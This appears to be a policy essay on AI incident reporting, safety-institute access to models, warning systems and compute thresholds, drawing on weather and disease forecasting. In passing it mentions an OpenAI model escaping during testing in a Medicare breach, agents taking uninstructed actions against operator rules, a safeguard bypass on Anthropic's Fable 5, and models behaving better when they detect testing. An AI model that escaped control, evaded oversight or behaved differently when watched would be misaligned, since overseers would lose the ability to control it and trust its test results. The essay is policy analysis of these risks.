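OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September 2026, six days after it emailed Services Australia. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety teams then decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but set no timetable for complex ones. The complex group is meant particularly for incidents involving outsiders, and OpenAI said it would have included the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans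 regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). It would presumably have included the Medicare breach too. The framework therefore sets no deadline for disclosing the incidents that people outside the company most need to know about.

A company that writes its own trigger can also set it too high. Fortune (2026) described a reported debate among about a dozen OpenAI employees over whether to alert the police to a ChatGPT user in Canada. They decided against it because her activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat, and she later carried out a mass shooting. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold. The model clause would not have helped, since it covers what models do, not what users may be planning. Reports about users would need a separate rule with privacy protections.

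Australia's recommendations of November 2026 come closest to the first part of the model clause. They include considering "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and exploring protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, Bot Mutiny reported. They also include a possible new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans a bill in 2027 and a regulator that can impose large penalties.

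According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, though the length of the reporting period is still unclear. Kolt and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement two years earlier. This is sensible if the protection covers the act of reporting, but if it also excused the underlying breach, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting promptly.

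These proposals focus on getting information from companies. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to have the expertise, security and independence to use it, but did not propose a duty to warn anyone else. Australia's two recommendations on reporting also concern what the government receives. In September, OpenAI's message took nine days to get from a Services Australia inbox to the AI Safety Institute, and a reporting deadline for companies would not have shortened that delay.

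## Features that depend on conditions AI does not share

A legislature could write a deadline or a compulsory reply into an AI law as easily as into a water law. Other features of the older warning systems would be harder to copy. The US National Weather Service can measure how often it is wrong because it issues thousands of warnings a year, and it watches storms with its own radar. Forecasting a storm does not change its path, and people who hear a tornado warning know to take shelter. An AI institute has few of these advantages, and nobody has found a measure of AI danger as dependable as wind speed is for storms.

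### A long record of similar events

Suppose that, over many years, 70% of a body's warnings turn out to be false alarms. The ratio over any n of those warnings will differ somewhat from 70% by chance. Its standard error, which measures how large that difference tends to be, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n).

| Warnings | Standard error | Likely range of the measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 percentage points | 40% to 100% |
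| 50 | 6 points | 57% to 83% |
| 200 | 3 points | 64% to 76% |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 68% to 72% |

If an AI institute as skilful as the Weather Service issued five warnings, there would be a one-in-six chance that all five were false. The cost-loss rule can justify warning of a danger that has a 4% probability, and if all five warnings were of that kind, the chance would be 82%.

It would also be hard to tell whether the institute was improving. To detect a fall in the ratio from 70% to 60% with reasonable confidence, an evaluator needs about 180 warnings from before the change and 180 from after it. The Weather Service issues 180 tornado warnings in about three weeks on average. An institute that issued five warnings a year would take 36 years to produce each set. The calculation assumes that warnings are independent, which probably understates the number needed, because one faulty test could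 lead an institute to issue several false warnings.

Solar flare forecasters have a similar but milder problem. At Japan's solar warning centre, between 55% and 75% of alarms for the most powerful flares, known as X-class, were false, according to *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017). The paper cautions that several common scores, including the Peirce skill score (the probability of detection minus the false alarm rate), shrink towards zero as events become very rare, however good the forecaster is. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) favours the Peirce score for rare events because it does not depend directly on how common they are. Both papers can be right, because forecasters usually catch a smaller share of events as these become rarer, which lowers the score even though its formula leaves out their frequency.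 Statisticians have designed another score that avoids this, but no score can make up for having too few events.

A partial substitute is to score the institute's forecasts of smaller, more frequent events. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An institute could publish the probability that companies will report more than ten control incidents next quarter, or that the next major model will complete a particular simulated attack. With 200 forecasts a year, evaluators could start to judge its record.

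Checking a forecaster's accuracy would take many forecasts because, as *Radar Maxima* (2025) points out for heavy rain, nobody can call a single forecast right or wrong unless it was 0% or 100%. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of 20 events, two of which happen, scores 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one who says 50% every time.

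Such a record would show whether events the institute gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but only for the kind of event it had forecast. In the Japanese study, all the common scores were higher at the threshold for moderate flares than at the one for X-class flares, so skill with ordinary events may overstate skill with extreme ones. The American definition also leaves out cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, so it would not test forecasts of crime. The count of incidents also depends on how many agents companies run and how honestly they report.

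### Independent observation

The Weather Service can watch any storm within range of its radar, but an AI institute can usually examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had limited to certain American organisations. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before the British institute did, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model.

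De Zoete said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the White House reportedly dropped its request (Reuters, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that month that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

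The gap was short, but Britain could do little except ask. Outsiders may not even learn of such gaps. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if the institute says nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether it found no danger in testing or never got to test the model.

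American terms of access are also voluntary. They come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The White House planned to show the detailed framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The American AI institute has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

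Access does not guarantee a thorough test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically receive limited access, technical information and time. It notes that the EU's code of practice expects developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not make clear what that means. A hurried test can miss a dangerous ability that a longer one would find. Unlike the weather a radar operator observes, a model's output depends on everything the tester gives it, including any sign that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

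A legal right of access would partly replace independent instruments. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of such a right as one of ten gaps in British law. In the United States, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models and information on their training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30.

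A right of access to AI models is more useful to the US government than to the British government, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country. But if the US government ordered a company to withhold the model, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

An institute can also test models without special permission once they are on sale, or download those whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make a model work. The results would come too late to stop the release but perhaps early enough to help people protect themselves. This is a good substitute when a danger takes months to spread, but it does not help when a model escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case.

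### A danger that reacts to the warning

The danger from an AI model, unlike the danger from a storm, depends partly on what developers, attackers, investors and governments do, and all of them can respond to a warning. A warning that a model is unusually good at hacking may lead banks to repair their systems, but it also shows criminals which model to look for.

Finance and disease reporting are therefore closer models for an AI warning law than weather is. In both, the people with the best information may lose money by sharing it, and the public's response can change the danger, as when a warning about a bank starts a run. So the rules in these fields cover who hears first and what those people may do next in much more detail than weather rules do.

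A response can also prevent the event, which makes a good warning look like a false alarm. Suppose an institute issues 100 warnings, 30 of which concern attacks that would otherwise happen. Its false alarm ratio should be 70%. If the recipients prevent half of those attacks, only 15 occur and the measured ratio rises to 85%, so an evaluator who looked only at the ratio would judge the warnings less accurate than they were.

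The events of June 2026 show how far reactions to a reported weakness can spread. The US government heard of a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model that had been on public sale for three days. On 12 June it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the concern, and the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish evidence that would let anyone check the company's account.

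The order ended the EU's access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Soon afterwards, at a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before similar actions, according to Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026).

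A developer that watched this happen could reasonably conclude that telling a government about a flaw is risky, much as a government may fear reporting an outbreak. Like the health regulations, an AI law could require governments to give reasons for their restrictions. A government that restricted a model after a warning would have to send its evidence to the developer and to allied institutes within 48 hours. This would not remove the developer's fear, but it would make an order based on weak evidence easier to challenge.

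Some AI dangers do not react this way. Telling a hospital's own staff in confidence about a faulty login page does not make the hospital more vulnerable. The simple rules for floods and lead pipes work well enough for such warnings.

### An action that the recipient can take

People can leave a flood plain and a city can hand out bottled water, but the possible responses to an AI warning depend on who receives it.

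| Recipient | Possible action | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a threatened computer system | Repair it or take it offline | Needs no special power |
| Developer | Stop training, delay release or withdraw the model | Free to act, but may not control copies that others run |
| UK government | Ask the developer to act | No general power to halt a model's release |
| US government | Ask the developer to act, or restrict foreign access | Export controls, but no licensing system |
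| EU AI Office | Require the developer to take measures | Powers under the AI Act |
| General public | Very little | No special power |

Warnings to system owners are the easiest case. Services Australia did not need a new statute to switch off its Medicare portal, and its staff knew how to do it.

Whether an AI developer acts on a warning depends on whether it agrees with the warning. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both companies told the Commons committee they would act on evidence of danger from British intelligence agencies or the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. But in June, Anthropic found the American evidence unconvincing and complied because it had received a legal order. If Britain had presented the same evidence with only a request,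 Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords claimed that the British institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic released the model anyway. Anthropic says that perfect protection is not currently possible and that its safeguards were stronger than those of any earlier model. Both accounts could be true, since finding a weakness does not settle whether it is serious enough to stop a release.

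The American government has used requests as well as orders. Later in June, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and the company agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Requests are quick, but a company can refuse them, and outsiders may never learn what the government asked for.

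Export controls were an awkward way to address a flaw in a product. The June order was the first known American use of them against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Its terms barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers from using Fable 5 but would have allowed an American criminal to keep using it. Officials used export controls because Congress had not given them a power designed for the purpose. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

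The Commons committee has proposed such a power for Britain. It wants a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute could then send its warning to the regulator, which would have authority to act on it. Valencia had a similar split, with one body forecasting the rain and another controlling the alert, so the law would need to set a deadline for the regulator's decision. The regulator also could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, so everyone who might be attacked with it would have to protect themselves.

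A warning about the general direction of AI is harder still to act on. After receiving the institute's letter in November, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he hopes the G20 countries will sign it at a summit in November 2027. These are sensible political steps, but they will not protect anyone from a danger that arrives in the spring. The cost-loss rule also helps little here, because nobody can estimate the cost of a protective measure before identifying it.

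Officials could prepare a list of actions in advance, as Japan did when it tied each level of alert to something residents should do. They could draw on the American guidance of October 2026, which recommends that companies restrict agents to an approved list of network addresses, build ways to terminate them rapidly, and start or resume a training run only when their leaders are satisfied with the controls. At a middle level of warning, a developer might have to confirm that it can stop its agents. At the highest level, it might have to stop them until an outsider had checked. The list would need frequent revision. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems.

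### Training compute as a trigger

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. As a rough rule, the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above, but few users would notice the difference.

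Regulators like this measure, usually called training compute, for good reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before building a model, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, fairly predictably.

But training compute is a poor predictor of how a company will release a model or who will use it. According to Greenberg Traurig, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards removed from Mythos. Their training compute is therefore the same, but in July 2026 anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic and the US government were still deciding which organisations could be trusted with Mythos 5.

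A model can also be highly capable without reaching the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: refining a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model compute more when it answers a question. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds distillation, in which a small model gains much of a large one's performance. A threshold on training counts little or none of the work these techniques involve.

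The AI Act's fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If that pace has continued since the Act became law in mid-2024, the largest training runs have grown about 32-fold. The paper also finds that regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves. A company near the threshold could claim that it had spread the computation over several models or wasted much of it, and regulators would find that as hard to check as a water utility's choice of which taps to test.

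A relative threshold would not go out of date so quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. But under that definition, a model that could attack a bank would leave the category once it fell more than a year behind, even if it was still just as capable of the attack.

Under the June executive order in the United States, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure the danger more directly than a count of computing operations does. However, outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a secret threshold, and officials could move the threshold without telling anyone. Tests also require access to the model, and they find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute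 Governance* (2025) makes that last point in defence of compute, which a regulator can count even when nobody knows what might go wrong.

A flawed threshold may still be better than none, depending on what the law requires when a model crosses it. Suppose that 20 models a year cross the threshold and two of them are dangerous, while a third dangerous model stays below it. Testing each of the 20 costs £500,000, or £10 million in total. If the tests find both dangerous models and prevent an average loss of £50 million from each, they save £100 million. The threshold is then clearly worth having, even though it misses one of the three dangerous models and nine in ten of the models it flags are not dangerous. If the law instead required a public warning about every model above the threshold, and each warning cost companies and their customers £10 million, the total cost would be £200 million,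 twice the saving.

Training compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for a duty to test but a poor one for a duty to warn. *Beyond Training* similarly calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen. The burden on industry would be small because only a few companies carry out such large training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The institute would also need permission to test a smaller model when it had reason for suspicion. Otherwise, developers would know exactly how large a model they could build without triggering a test.
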